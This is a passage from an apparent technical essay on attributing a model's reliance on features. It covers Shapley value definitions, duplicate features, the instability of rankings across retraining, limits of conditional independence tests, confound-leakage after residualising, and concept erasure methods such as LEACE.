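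Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional definition because someone studying an algorithm wants to know what happens when an input is set to a certain value, and setting X₂ does not change X₁. SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, started from the conditional definition and used the interventional average as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional average is the right quantity to compute, so approximating the conditional definition more closely would make the results worse.

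*True to the Model or True to the Data?* defends both definitions, for different purposes. One of its examples is a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using health-survey data on 25,535 people. Conditional attribution gave credit to body mass index, which was not in the model. According to the paper, such credit can reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute that its developers excluded, though a simple correlation analysis could also do so.

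In a second example, a model predicted which borrowers would default. For each applicant, the experimenters ranked the features by their Shapley values and set the top ones to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. This result was almost certain and illustrates the definition more than it tests it, because in a linear model the interventional value of a feature is exactly how much the prediction changes when that feature moves to its average.

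Conditional attribution did better than interventional attribution when the goal was to explain the process that generated the data. In one experiment, researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response from 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, which tends to pick one feature from a correlated group, and the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one. But interventional attribution also recovered more of them when the researchers replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated features, so part of the conditional ranking's advantage had come from making up for the lasso's arbitrary selection among correlated genes.

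Interventional attribution measures the right quantity for reliance, which is defined by changing one input and holding the others fixed. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* also recommends it whenever the aim is to explain the model itself. However, it runs the model on unrealistic inputs. At a correlation of 0.9, the difference X₁ − X₂ has a standard deviation of 0.45, so the pair (2, −2), with a difference of 4, is almost nine standard deviations from the mean. Yet the interventional average at x₁ = 2 gives 2.3% of its weight to values of X₂ below −2. In the essay case, it could combine 900 words with the paragraph count of a 50-word note. The network was not trained on such inputs, so its outputs may be erratic. Sarpong and Commey list this among the common ways attribution fails.

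### Features that duplicate each other

A scorer that counts words and a scorer that counts spaces give the same marks to normally typed essays. Their marks differ only on essays with double or missing spaces.

If X₁ = X₂ in every row, the models f = X₁, f = X₂ and f = 3X₁ − 2X₂ produce identical tables, so no analysis of the table can distinguish them, however many rows it has. Residualising one feature and the output on the other feature leaves zero in every row for both, so the coefficient is 0/0. Software may still print a number because of rounding error.

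A feature doesn't have to be an exact copy to cause this problem. Suppose a scorer uses only whether an essay exceeds 500 words, and the table also contains the word count. The word count determines whether the essay exceeds 500 words, so the feature the scorer uses has no residual given the word count. The word count does have a residual given that feature, but the output doesn't vary among essays with the same value of the feature. Neither feature therefore shows any effect given the other. Du and colleagues give a similar example with a variable and its square.

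Near-duplicates do leave a residual, but a small one, and errors in the regressions can swamp it. Take f = X₁ again and suppose that regularisation shrinks every prediction by 5%, so that the analyst subtracts 0.95 times the correct conditional mean from both X₂ and f. The coefficient on X₂, which the model does not use, should be zero:

| Correlation of X₁ and X₂ | Variance of the true X₂ residual | Coefficient on the unused X₂ |
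|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.11 |
| 0.999 | 0.0020 | 0.56 |
| 0.9999 | 0.00020 | 0.93 |

The error is the same 5% in every row. As the true residual shrinks, what remains of X₂ becomes mostly leftover X₁, the feature the model uses.

For exact duplicates, only inputs outside the data can settle which one the model relies on. Let X₁ and X₂ be 0 or 1 with equal probability and always equal, and let the model return 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1). Call its outputs on the two inputs that never occur a at (1, 0) and b at (0, 1). For the case (1, 1), the interventional credits are

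(1 + a − b)/4 for X₁  and  (1 − a + b)/4 for X₂.

If f = X₁, then a = 1 and b = 0, and the credits are correctly 1/2 and 0. But if a = 9 and b = 0, the credits are 2.5 and −2, even though the model behaves sensibly on every input it will receive. The split depends entirely on a and b, which are outputs for inputs the model will never receive. Conditional attribution gives each feature 1/4 whatever a and b are, so it cannot distinguish f = X₁ from f = X₂.

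To keep the inputs realistic, an analyst can change both copies together. This shows whether the model relies on the pair, which may be all that matters if the two will always agree. It doesn't show what would happen if they differed, for instance because someone began recording one of them differently.

Training does little to determine a and b. Suppose a linear model w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ learns by gradient descent, with no penalty on the weights, to predict the common value of two duplicates. Because the two inputs are always equal, each step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value. Training stops when the weights sum to 1. Weights that start at 0.7 and −0.4 end at 1.05 and −0.05. Swapping the starting values swaps the final ones, and the two trained models make identical predictions on the data but rely mainly on different features.

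### Rankings that change when a model is retrained

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this observation into a theorem. They suppose that some method gives every feature an importance score in every trained model, and they consider three properties that a ranking of the features might have:

- It is faithful to a model if it places feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher score in that model.
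- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
- It is complete if it orders every pair of features, with no ties.

The main assumption, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property, is that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that scores the first higher and another that scores the second higher. No ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete. A complete ranking must put one of the two features above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is stable, it does so for every model. But some model gives k the higher score, so the ranking is not faithful to that model. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

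The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. Caraker and colleagues derive that assumption for features that are interchangeable in the data-generating process, when training is random and treats the features alike. Either order is then equally likely. Correlation between features is not enough for the assumption to hold. In data on 32,581 loans, they found three correlated pairs of features, one with a correlation of 0.86, but none was unstable because the features in each pair differed clearly in importance.

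Instability was much greater in a dataset of tumour measurements. Two measures of tumour size, with a correlation of 0.98, changed order in 48% of comparisons between 50 boosted-tree models. Of all 435 pairs of features, 37% changed order in more than a tenth of comparisons between the tree models, and 87% did so with neural networks. Random error in the scores explains little of the neural-network figure, because recomputing the scores of one fixed network 20 times made only 11% of pairs that unstable. The 37% for trees is probably too high, because each model had its own split into training and test cases. When all the models shared the same split, the figure fell to 23%.

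Caraker and colleagues conclude that audits based on such scores are unreliable, because two auditors who train the same architecture with different random seeds can reach opposite conclusions. That is a problem for claims about a training procedure, but the auditors may both be right about the particular network each examined. The theorem allows a faithful and complete ranking for a single fixed network, though it rules out applying that ranking to another network.

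One way to avoid the conflict is to allow ties. Caraker and colleagues average the scores over many trained models, so that interchangeable features come out nearly equal. For the two measures of tumour size, two averages over 25 models each still had a 30% chance of ranking them in different orders. They report no disagreement with 50 models, but they had only 50 to draw from, and by their formula, about 120 are needed. An average over models also doesn't describe any single model, so it can't show what a deployed network relies on.

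The conflict also disappears if one feature has a sufficiently larger effect than the other, although it is unclear how much larger. At a correlation of 0.9, the order in one of their experiments still changed in 48% of comparisons when the effects differed by 0.2, and stopped changing only when they differed by 1. In another experiment, the order did not change at a difference of 0.2.

Breaking the correlation works whatever the size of the effects. For causes in the world, this requires an experiment that sets one variable without changing the other, which may be impossible. With a network whose inputs are numbers, an analyst can feed in any combination, but this brings back the problem of unrealistic inputs.

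### Sharing the credit on purpose

Du and colleagues treat duplicate features differently, and their method, Disentangled Feature Importance, assigns importance to both. If X₁ and X₂ both equal U, and Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + noise, scores that measure what a feature adds to the others are zero for both, whatever the values of β₁ and β₂. This is useful for choosing a short list of features, since either one is redundant, but misleading for someone who wants to know where the predictive signal is.

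It first maps the correlated features to independent variables Z₁, …, Z_d. It measures how much the expected outcome, η(Z), varies with each Zⱼ when the others are fixed, then passes this importance back to the original features according to how strongly each one responds to Zⱼ. The score of feature l is

φₗ = Σⱼ E[Var(η(Z) | Z₋ⱼ) × (∂Sₗ/∂zⱼ)²],

where Z₋ⱼ stands for all the variables except Zⱼ and Sₗ(z) is the average of feature l at Z = z. For Gaussian features and a linear outcome, the scores reproduce a classical way of dividing up the explained variance. Applied to f = X₁ with a correlation of 0.9, it gives 0.595 to X₁ and 0.405 to X₂.

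The second number would be a false positive if it were used as evidence that the model relies on the feature. But Du and colleagues are studying how features relate to the outcome in the population, and they use a fitted model only to estimate that relationship. A high score means that a feature carries the signal, even if other features carry it too.

The scores also depend on the choice of independent variables. Let f = X₁, where X₁ and X₂ both equal a standard normal variable U. If Z₁ = U and Z₂ is unrelated noise, both features score 1. If instead U = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2, with Z₁ and Z₂ independent and standard normal, both score 1/2. Du and colleagues acknowledge this and ask users to fix the mapping in advance and report it.

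### What a table of cases can certify

When C contains every other input, checking whether f varies with X in the data amounts to testing whether f and X are conditionally independent given C. Ordinary independence is easy to test by shuffling one column, which breaks any link with the other. Repeated shuffling shows how strong an association chance alone produces. Doing the same at fixed C requires several cases with the same C, and if C includes a continuous variable, its values almost never repeat.

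Shah and Peters proved that no test can control its false positives in every such situation and still detect anything, but their theorem assumes that the variables have a joint density. A network's output has no joint density with X and C, because they determine it exactly. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves a version that does apply, because it requires only that no single value of C has positive probability.

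Suppose an analyst has 1,000 cases from a network that relies on X, and a test with a false positive rate of at most 5%. Now imagine a second population made up of a billion cases drawn from the same source. Each value of C occurs only once in this population, so C determines both X and f, and the two are conditionally independent given C. The test therefore rejects conditional independence in at most 5% of samples from the second population. But 1,000 random draws from a billion cases include a repeat with a probability of only about 0.0005, and a sample without repeats looks exactly like one from the original source. The test can therefore reject in at most 5.05% of samples from the original source, and a larger second population brings this limit down towards 5%.

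The list corresponds to a network that does not use X and has memorised an output for each value of C. No finite table can rule out such a network without further assumptions. This can happen even when the dependent distribution is not close to any conditionally independent one. Shah and Peters describe a dependent distribution that differs from every conditionally independent one by at least 1/24 in the probability of some event, and a valid test has no power against it.

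A weaker guarantee helps only partly. Many practical tests guarantee that the false positive rate approaches 5% in each situation as the sample grows, with no guarantee at any particular sample size. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proves that for any such test, there are dependent distributions for which its power stays arbitrarily close to 5% however large the sample. This is because C can carry information in digits too small to notice. If someone wrote the value of X into the digits of C after the tenth decimal place, C would determine X, but the table would look the same to ten places. Sutherland also constructs a test of this weaker kind that does better than chance against every dependence and, given enough data, always detects those above a chosen strength. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025)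 describes the remaining failures as blind spots: for any dependent case, there is an independent one that the test cannot distinguish from it.

Assumptions can restore the power to detect dependence, and three that Sutherland lists have simple counterparts for a network. The first is that C takes only discrete values that repeat, such as whole numbers of rubric points. If C contains every input except X, two cases with the same C but different outputs prove that the network relies on X, without a statistical test.

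The second is smoothness. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) reviews tests that assume distributions change only gradually with C, so that cases with similar C are nearly comparable. For a network, a limit on the output's slope is enough. If the output can change by at most 2 per unit of C, and two cases differ in C by 0.1, their outputs can differ by at most 0.2 because of C. A difference of 0.5 would prove that the network relies on X. Such a limit can be calculated from the network's weights, but it is often too loose to be useful.

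The third is that the analyst knows the distribution of X given C and can sample from it. *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Watson and Wright, 2019) uses this to test features in any predictive model. The method replaces a feature with a knockoff, the synthetic imitation described earlier, and tests whether the model predicts Y less accurately. Making good knockoffs requires assumptions about the data, and the test can miss reliance that doesn't improve accuracy, such as a scorer's response to a feature that human raters ignore.

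Replacing the recorded outcome Y with the model's output f removes both limitations. The prediction error on the real inputs is then zero, and the error on the altered inputs is the squared change in the output. Any nonzero error on the altered inputs proves that the model relies on X, even if the knockoff is a poor imitation, because the two inputs differ only in X. The quality of the imitation affects only how realistic the altered inputs are.

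The hypothesis that X does not affect the average outcome at fixed C is weaker than conditional independence, but the two are equivalent for a network without noise. *Testing Conditional Mean Independence Using Generative Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares ten earlier tests of this hypothesis, none of which combines good performance with many variables, a guaranteed false positive rate in large samples, and sensitivity to effects as small as n^(−1/2). The paper proposes a test with all three properties, provided the product of the test's two estimation errors shrinks fast enough. With a noiseless output, this test may have the same problem as Shah and Peters's, because the output's residuals are again only estimation error.

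Someone who can run the network can prove that it relies on X without any of these tests, by changing X alone and seeing the output change. Seeing no change proves much less, since an essay scorer might respond to length only in essays longer than any the analyst tried. To rule that out, the analyst needs a limit on how much the output can change between and beyond the inputs tested.

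## What residualising leaves behind for a nonlinear model

An analyst who has only a table of cases might residualise the features on C, train a nonlinear model on the residuals, and see how well it predicts the outcome and which features it uses. Subtracting a conditional mean removes only the dependence of each feature's average on C. A nonlinear model can use other kinds of dependence, so its success may come partly from information about C rather than from the features themselves.

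### Dependence beyond the mean

Let C and e be independent standard normal variables, and let X = C·e. When C is near zero, X is also near zero, and when C is 3, X varies widely. Its average is zero at every value of C, so even perfect residualising changes nothing. Yet the size of X reveals the size of C:

- Cov(X², C²) = E[C⁴]E[e²] − 1 = 3 − 1 = 2
- Var(X²) = E[C⁴]E[e⁴] − 1 = 9 − 1 = 8 and Var(C²) = 2
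- correlation = 2 / √(8 × 2) = 0.5

Flexible residualising solved the earlier C² example by removing the curve that the average of X followed, but here there is no curve to remove. If an outcome depends on C alone, a linear model cannot predict it from X, because X is uncorrelated with every function of C. A network that can compute something like a square will predict it fairly well. *Adversarial Dependence Minimization* (2025) gives a similar example, in which the spread of one variable changes with the other but its mean does not, whereas independence requires the whole distribution to stay the same.

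Subtraction removes all information about C from X if X is a function of C plus noise that is independent of C. *Conditional Independence Testing via Latent Representation Learning* (2022) notes that many tests rely on this assumption. The assumption fails when the noise is not additive, and usually also when X influences C rather than the reverse.

In that last case, subtraction can add information about C. Let X be 1 for essays with a title and −1 for the rest, in equal numbers, and let C be a neatness score equal to X plus standard normal noise. X has only two possible values, so it gives only a rough idea of C. The conditional mean of X given C is tanh(C), an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. Subtracting it leaves a residual of 1 − tanh(C) for a titled essay, which is always positive, and −1 − tanh(C) for an untitled one, which is always negative. You can therefore tell X from the sign of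 the residual, and then calculate C exactly from its size. For example, a residual of 0.036 means that the essay has a title and that C is close to 2.

### Confound-leakage

Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) showed in *Confound-leakage* that this happens in practice. They studied a standard procedure in medicine and neuroscience, which subtracts from each feature its linear regression on C, then trains a nonlinear model on the residuals to predict the outcome, which is left unadjusted. Confound-leakage occurs when the subtraction adds information about C to the features and the model uses it.

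To study the strongest possible case, they used the outcome as C. Removing the outcome from the features should make prediction worse. They tested this on a bank's records, using a decision tree to predict which customers would open a term deposit. A decision tree sorts cases by comparing one feature at a time with a threshold, and theirs made at most two comparisons per case. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

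The tree's AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.98. The residualised features were almost the same as the originals, with a median correlation of 0.99, but the new tree used different features from the first tree.

Residualising could improve accuracy by uncovering a real signal. This would happen if X were the sum of that signal and C, and C were unrelated to the outcome. To rule this out, Hamdan and colleagues shuffled each feature among the customers before residualising, which destroys any real signal. The tree's AUC on the shuffled features was 0.52 without residualising and 0.98 with it, so the subtraction must have added the information.

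They repeated the comparison on ten public datasets with several kinds of model:

| Model | Datasets on which removing the outcome improved prediction |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 8 of 10 |
| Random forest (an average of many trees) | 7 of 10 |
| Multilayer perceptron (a neural network with one hidden layer) | 7 of 10 |
| Support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel | 5 of 10 |

Logistic regression, which is linear, did worse after the removal, as expected. A real nuisance covariate leaks less than the outcome does. With simulated covariates whose correlation with the outcome ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, random forests did better on five of the ten datasets for at least one correlation level.

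### Features with few distinct values

Suppose 50 of 100 low-scoring essays have a title and 51 of 100 high-scoring ones do. Titles are nearly useless for telling the two groups apart. Now code a title as 1 and its absence as 0, and subtract each group's average:

| | With a title | Without a title |
|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring essays | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| High-scoring essays | 0.49 | −0.51 |

The residual has exactly zero correlation with the group, but each of its four values occurs in only one group. A tree with three thresholds can separate the groups perfectly, and will do so on new essays too, because the analyst subtracts the same two averages from them.

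If exactly half of each group had titles, the residuals would take only two values and there would be no leakage. Hamdan and colleagues simulated this balanced case and found an AUC of 0.50. When they swapped two values of the feature within each fold, the AUC after residualising rose to 1.00. In heart disease data, a decision tree with two yes-or-no features had 117 nodes and an AUC of 0.74 before residualising, compared with five nodes and an AUC of 0.99 afterwards.

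Whole numbers cause the same problem. If essays with two rubric points average 312.4 words and those with four average 498.7, every above-average residual ends in .6 in the first group and .3 in the second, so the decimal identifies the group. When C is continuous, the residual's distance from the nearest possible value of the feature can reveal C in the same way. In another simulation, Hamdan and colleagues rounded a random feature to one decimal place and used an unrelated continuous outcome as C. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions explain. R² is negative when the predictions are worse than always guessing the average. Residualising raised R² from −0.08 to 0.70. Without the rounding, R² stayed below −1.

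### Skewed and uneven distributions

Leakage can also occur when a feature's distribution has a different shape at different values of C. Suppose essays with two rubric points have about 200 or about 600 words, equally often, and essays with four points all have about 600. If the groups are equally large, length alone predicts the number of points correctly at most 75% of the time, because a 600-word essay could belong to either group. Subtracting the group averages of 400 and 600 leaves residuals of −200 or 200 in the first group and 0 in the second. A nonlinear model can now tell the groups apart every time, because their residuals no longer overlap.

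Hamdan and colleagues simulated a feature of this kind. The outcome was a binary variable C plus noise, and the feature was related to the outcome only through C. Residualising raised a tree's R² from 0.29 to 0.42. Knowing C exactly would give an R² of about 0.50.

Skewed features can leak information about C even if they are unrelated to it. In a finite sample, the fitted slope on C is never exactly zero, so subtracting the fit shifts each feature slightly by an amount that depends on C. If the distribution has a sharp lower edge, the edge shifts too, and very low residuals become a clue to C. Each clue is weak, but a model can combine many of them. With 100 independent skewed features and the outcome used as C, a random forest reached an R² of 0.23, compared with −0.04 for 100 normally distributed features.

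The evidence about networks comes only from the seven datasets in the benchmark comparison. The detailed simulations all used trees or forests. A tree can place a threshold between −0.51 and −0.50 as easily as anywhere else, while a network needs very large weights to react to such a small difference. Hamdan and colleagues expect networks to exploit tiny differences too, but they did not test this in their simulations, and the benchmark does not show which mechanism the networks used.

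### A diagnosis that improved too much

In the journal version of the study, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) describe a classifier for diagnosing attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from speech recordings, using 6,016 features from 126 people. People with ADHD are often depressed as well, and the classifier was supposed to detect ADHD rather than depression.

A random forest had an AUC of 0.71 on the original features. After linear residualising on age, sex, education and a depression score, its AUC rose to 0.86. Residualising on the depression score alone raised it to 0.91, and shuffled features reached 0.84. In the 2022 version, features predicted from the depression score alone also had an AUC of 0.84. Residualising had apparently given the shuffled speech features about as much information about the diagnosis as the depression score itself contains.

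All the speech features were continuous, so Hamdan and colleagues attribute the leakage to non-normal distributions. The forests trained before and after residualising shared none of their ten most important features, and the top features of each ranked very low in the other. The model was more accurate after residualising, but its feature rankings would have misled someone who wanted to know which aspects of speech reveal ADHD.

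### Whether residualising the outcome helps

Forming the residualised pair also means subtracting E[Y | C] from the outcome, which Hamdan and colleagues did not do. This blocks the simplest form of leakage. If the average of Y does not depend on X once C is known, then Ỹ averages zero at every combination of X and C, so no function of X̃ can predict it, however much information X̃ carries about C. In the simulation with the yes-or-no C, subtracting each group's average outcome would leave only noise.

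The protection depends on an accurate estimate of E[Y | C]. If the true relation is curved and the analyst subtracts a straight line, the residual outcome still depends on C, and a model can predict it using leaked information. When the output f is noiseless, a model can predict even a small error this way.

It also protects only against concluding that some feature matters when none does. If one feature does matter, leaked information about C can make another look useful. In the earlier example with Y = X₁², the unused feature X₂ looked useful because C could be inferred from its size.

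### What remains in a residualised score

An analyst can also residualise the output of an existing model and examine what is left. Weon and Kang did this with a classifier that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. They linearly removed surface features from its scores, then tested whether the adjusted score could still be used to predict the output of a simple model that uses only those features. The AUC of a linear probe, a linear model trained to make this prediction from the score, fell from 0.627 to 0.451. But a random forest's AUC rose from 0.581 to 0.827, and a small neural network's rose similarly.

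Weon and Kang suggest that this happens because the classifier's scores are mostly close to 0 or 1. If the original score is 1 and the part predicted from surface features is 0.3, the residual is 0.7, and anyone who knows that scores are usually 0 or 1 can work out the 0.3. The neatness scores of the titled essays could be recovered in the same way. Many classifiers produce extreme probabilities, so this could be a common problem when f replaces Y.

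The problem was not universal. On a second collection of sentence pairs, the forest's AUC fell slightly, from 0.929 to 0.895, and in several question-answering datasets the probes found almost nothing after the adjustment. Stronger removal can also make the score nearly useless. Unregularised regression with 8,000 features and 2,400 cases left no detectable trace of the surface verdict, but it reduced the score's AUC for the correct answer from 0.958 to 0.534.

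In a broader check, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, 2026) trained language models to predict human preferences from text, such as which stories readers would upvote or which papers would be cited most. For each of 13 tasks, they listed between 22 and 70 nuisance variables, such as the length of a text or the position of an answer on the page. They linearly residualised each model's score on the whole list, using cross-fitting, and trained four kinds of probe to recover the nuisance variables from the residual. They repeated this with shuffled values to see how well a probe could do by chance.

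The linear probe did no better than chance in any task, as intended. At least one nonlinear probe beat chance in seven of the 13 tasks. In those seven, the nuisance variables accounted for 2% to 11% of the residual's variance, with a median of 2.4%. Before residualising, they had accounted for 20% to 57% of the score's variance. Removing the nonlinear part as well made little practical difference, lowering the AUC for human preferences by at most 0.021, and by no more than 0.005 in eight tasks.

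This residue is much smaller than the leakage on the bank data, but Spangher and colleagues residualised a single number on dozens of variables, whereas Hamdan and colleagues gave a model many features from which to reconstruct one variable. A network's internal features offer more room for leakage. In the one task where Spangher and colleagues linearly erased a concept from a hidden layer of 4,096 numbers, a small network could still predict the concept from that layer with an AUC of 0.96.

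They also ran a placebo test. Residualising on 50 variables lowers a score's accuracy even if the variables are irrelevant, because each fitted coefficient differs slightly from zero by chance and the subtraction therefore adds noise. To measure this effect, they shuffled the rows of the nuisance table, so that each text received another text's values, and repeated the whole procedure:

| Task | AUC before | AUC after real residualising | Drop | Drop with the placebo |
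|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes for jokes | 0.747 | 0.641 | 0.106 | 0.004 |
| News coverage of press releases | 0.774 | 0.729 | 0.045 | 0.034 |

For jokes, almost all of the drop comes from variance that the score shares with the nuisance variables. For press releases, about three quarters of the drop is estimation noise, so an analyst without the placebo would have greatly overestimated how much of the model's accuracy came from the nuisance variables. The placebo accounted for 42% to 73% of the drop in three tasks and at most 26% in the other ten.

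### Correcting the predictions instead of the features

Many models pass a weighted sum of their inputs through a nonlinear function. Linear residualising makes the sum uncorrelated with C, but the function's output can still be correlated with C. Suppose C marks two groups, and the residualised sum is −1 or 1 in the first and −3 or 3 in the second, with equal probability. The sum averages zero in both groups. If the model subtracts 3 and applies the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, its average prediction is 7% in the first group and 25% in the second.

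Rügamer, Kolb and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing Orthogonalization for Models with Non-Linearities*, propose a correction for this. Orthogonalising is another word for linear residualising, and their generalised version works on the predictions. For a logistic model, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. The prediction model computes f = h(γᵀX), where γ is a set of weights and h is the logistic curve.
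2. A checking model tries to predict f from the nuisance covariates using the same curve, f ≈ h(b₀ + bᵀC). The predictions count as corrected if every coefficient in b is zero.
3. In the best-fitting checking model, the errors are uncorrelated with C. If b is zero, the checking model predicts the same value for every case, so its errors are just f minus a constant. It follows that b is zero exactly when f itself is uncorrelated with C.
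4. The method therefore retrains the weights γ to predict the outcome as well as possible, subject to the condition that f is uncorrelated with C in the training data.

A simpler way to satisfy the condition would be to subtract from f its linear prediction from C, but this can produce impossible probabilities, such as −0.05 when f is 0.05 and the amount to subtract is 0.10. Retraining avoids this because it keeps the curve in place. The algorithm adds a penalty for any remaining correlation and increases the penalty's weight until the correlation disappears.

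Rügamer and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays. A pre-trained network had turned each image into a list of numbers, and a logistic model used these to predict whether the patient had fluid around the lungs. The patient's age, sex and race were not inputs, but the checking model found that the predictions depended on them:

| Correction | Coefficient of age | Coefficient of race (Black) | Coefficient of sex (male) |
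|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.237 | −0.483 | 0.064 |
| Linear residualising of the features | 0.453 | −0.117 | 0.014 |
| Generalised orthogonalisation | −0.011 | −0.001 | 0.001 |

Linear residualising left a fifth of the age coefficient, and the generalised method removed almost all of it. The AUC for the diagnosis rose by 0.02.

None of these coefficients measures reliance, because any accurate model's predictions will rise with age if the condition is more common among older patients. The correction also produces a new logistic model with different weights. Its success shows that the predictions don't need a linear link to age, but doesn't show what the original model used.

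A zero coefficient in the checking model rules out only an overall linear association. If three equally large age groups are coded as −1, 0 and 1, and the model predicts 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 for them, the coefficient for age is zero even though age completely determines the prediction. The coefficient can also be zero if predictions vary more among older patients but have the same average, or if age has opposite effects for men and women. Rügamer and colleagues acknowledge that their condition does not imply independence. When they repeated the check on four other datasets with a random forest as the checking model, they found significant dependence after correction in only one, a set of bank data. The correction may therefore remove much of the curved dependence in practice, but the theory doesn't guarantee this.

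They also state a theorem that linearly residualising the features is enough if the checking model, like the network, uses ReLU, the most common nonlinear function in neural networks, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The proof contains a sign error, and a counterexample with three cases refutes the theorem. Suppose C is 1, 1 and −2, and the residualised sum is 1, −1 and 0, so the two are uncorrelated. After ReLU, the predictions are 1, 0 and 0, and the best-fitting checking model has a coefficient of 0.5 on C instead of zero.

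### Checking for leakage

A model that predicts better after residualising than before is a simple warning sign. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* describes models that used features of people's speech to predict scores on the Trail Making Test, a timed test of attention and mental flexibility. The models did slightly better when the researchers removed age, sex and education, all of which were strongly related to the scores. The researchers conclude that information about these variables had leaked into the features. That is plausible, but residualising can also improve prediction by removing noise.

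Repeating the analysis on shuffled features, as with the bank data, helps decide between these explanations, but it can miss leakage. In the simulation where residualising raised a tree's R² from 0.29 to 0.42, shuffled features gave an R² of −0.01. This check missed the leakage because the leakage depended on the feature having a different distribution in each group, and shuffling removed that difference.

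Hamdan and colleagues found that the increase from 0.29 to 0.42 returned when they shuffled the feature separately within each group. This shuffling preserves the relation between X and C but removes any information about the outcome that X adds to C, so residualising cannot uncover a hidden signal. Any shuffling at fixed C requires repeated values of C, so the analyst has to group the values of a continuous C, and differences within a group can then distort the result. Hamdan and colleagues know of no procedure that can definitively exclude leakage.

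Placebo covariates, made by shuffling whole rows of C as Spangher and colleagues did, show how much of a change comes from estimation noise. They are most useful when there are many covariates and few cases, but they cannot show whether the real C can still be decoded from the residuals.

To test that, the analyst trains nonlinear probes to predict C from X̃, or from f̃ if the output is of interest, and measures their accuracy on held-out cases. It helps to use at least one tree-based probe and one network, since a tree can easily separate nearly equal values and a network may be better at smooth patterns. Each probe should be given all the residualised features together, because information about C too weak to detect in one feature can add up across a hundred. Repeating the test with C shuffled shows the accuracy expected by chance.

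Distance correlation can check whether the residuals still depend on C without a trained probe. It measures whether cases that are far apart in C also tend to be far apart in the residuals, and with unlimited data it is zero only if the two are independent. For X = C·e, it would detect the dependence that ordinary correlation misses. *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization* (2025) uses squared distance correlation to measure how strongly a network's last hidden layer depends on a confounder in artificial images.

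A probe that recovers C shows that C is available to a nonlinear model, but the model under study may still ignore it. If every probe fails, a different kind of model, or one trained on more data, may be able to recover C.

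## Residualising the features a network has learned

An analyst can also remove C after training, from the network's learned features. In most networks, the earlier layers turn the input into a list of learned features H, often hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a final linear layer returns a weighted sum of them, f = b₀ + wᵀH. If the analyst subtracts from each feature its linear prediction from C, every such sum becomes uncorrelated with C.

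*Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* (2023) applied this to networks that read chest X-rays. The AUC for predicting a patient's sex from one network's features fell from 0.979 to 0.507, close to chance. A linear regression on another network's features explained 53% of the variance in patients' ages before the procedure and none after it.

### Linear concept erasure

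Residualising requires the value of C for every new case. Linear concept erasure requires C only while the analyst fits the correction. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, introduced the best-known version, least-squares concept erasure. It has three steps:

1. Transform H so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated.
2. Remove the direction that covaries with C, or several directions if C has several columns.
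3. Undo the transformation from step 1.

For a single covariate, LEACE is the same as predicting C from H by linear regression and residualising H on the prediction. The result can be very different from that of ordinary residualising. If the only feature is X = C + e, the prediction of C is proportional to X, so LEACE removes X entirely, whereas ordinary residualising leaves e.

When C is a group label, no linear model can predict the group from LEACE-corrected features better than a constant guess, under any convex loss. This guarantee holds exactly when the corrected features have the same mean in every group, or equivalently, zero covariance with C. Among all linear corrections with this property, LEACE changes the features least in mean square. The guarantee applies to the data used to fit the correction, and nonlinear models may still recover C.

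Analysts can also use concept erasure to test reliance, by erasing a concept inside a working network and measuring how its output changes. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the input to every layer of several language models. In one of them, LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model uses the erased directions. The size of the effect is less certain, because an older erasure method raised the error to 3.24, probably by damaging other information.

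In a second experiment, a classifier predicted people's professions from short biographies, using features from the language model BERT. Erasing gender from these features lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. It also lowered a measure of the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their true profession, from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier, which is the network's last layer, on the erased features raised accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the gap measure to 0.158.

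He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a result that may explain this. In one of their datasets, of 19,237 chest X-rays, the task is to detect a collapsed lung, and C records whether the patient has a chest tube. About 88% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. Suppose a score computed from the erased features is one point higher on average for patients with a collapsed lung, whether or not they have a tube. This alone would make the tube group's average 0.77 points higher than the other group's. Erasure removes the overall correlation between the score and tubes by making the two averages equal, so patients with a tube must score 0.77 points lower on average than patients without one who have the same diagnosis.

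This happens whenever C is associated with the task and the erased features still carry a linear signal about the task. In the experiments, chest tubes remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis after LEACE. Instead, He and colleagues propose removing the covariance within each diagnosis, which leaves an overall association between the features and C.

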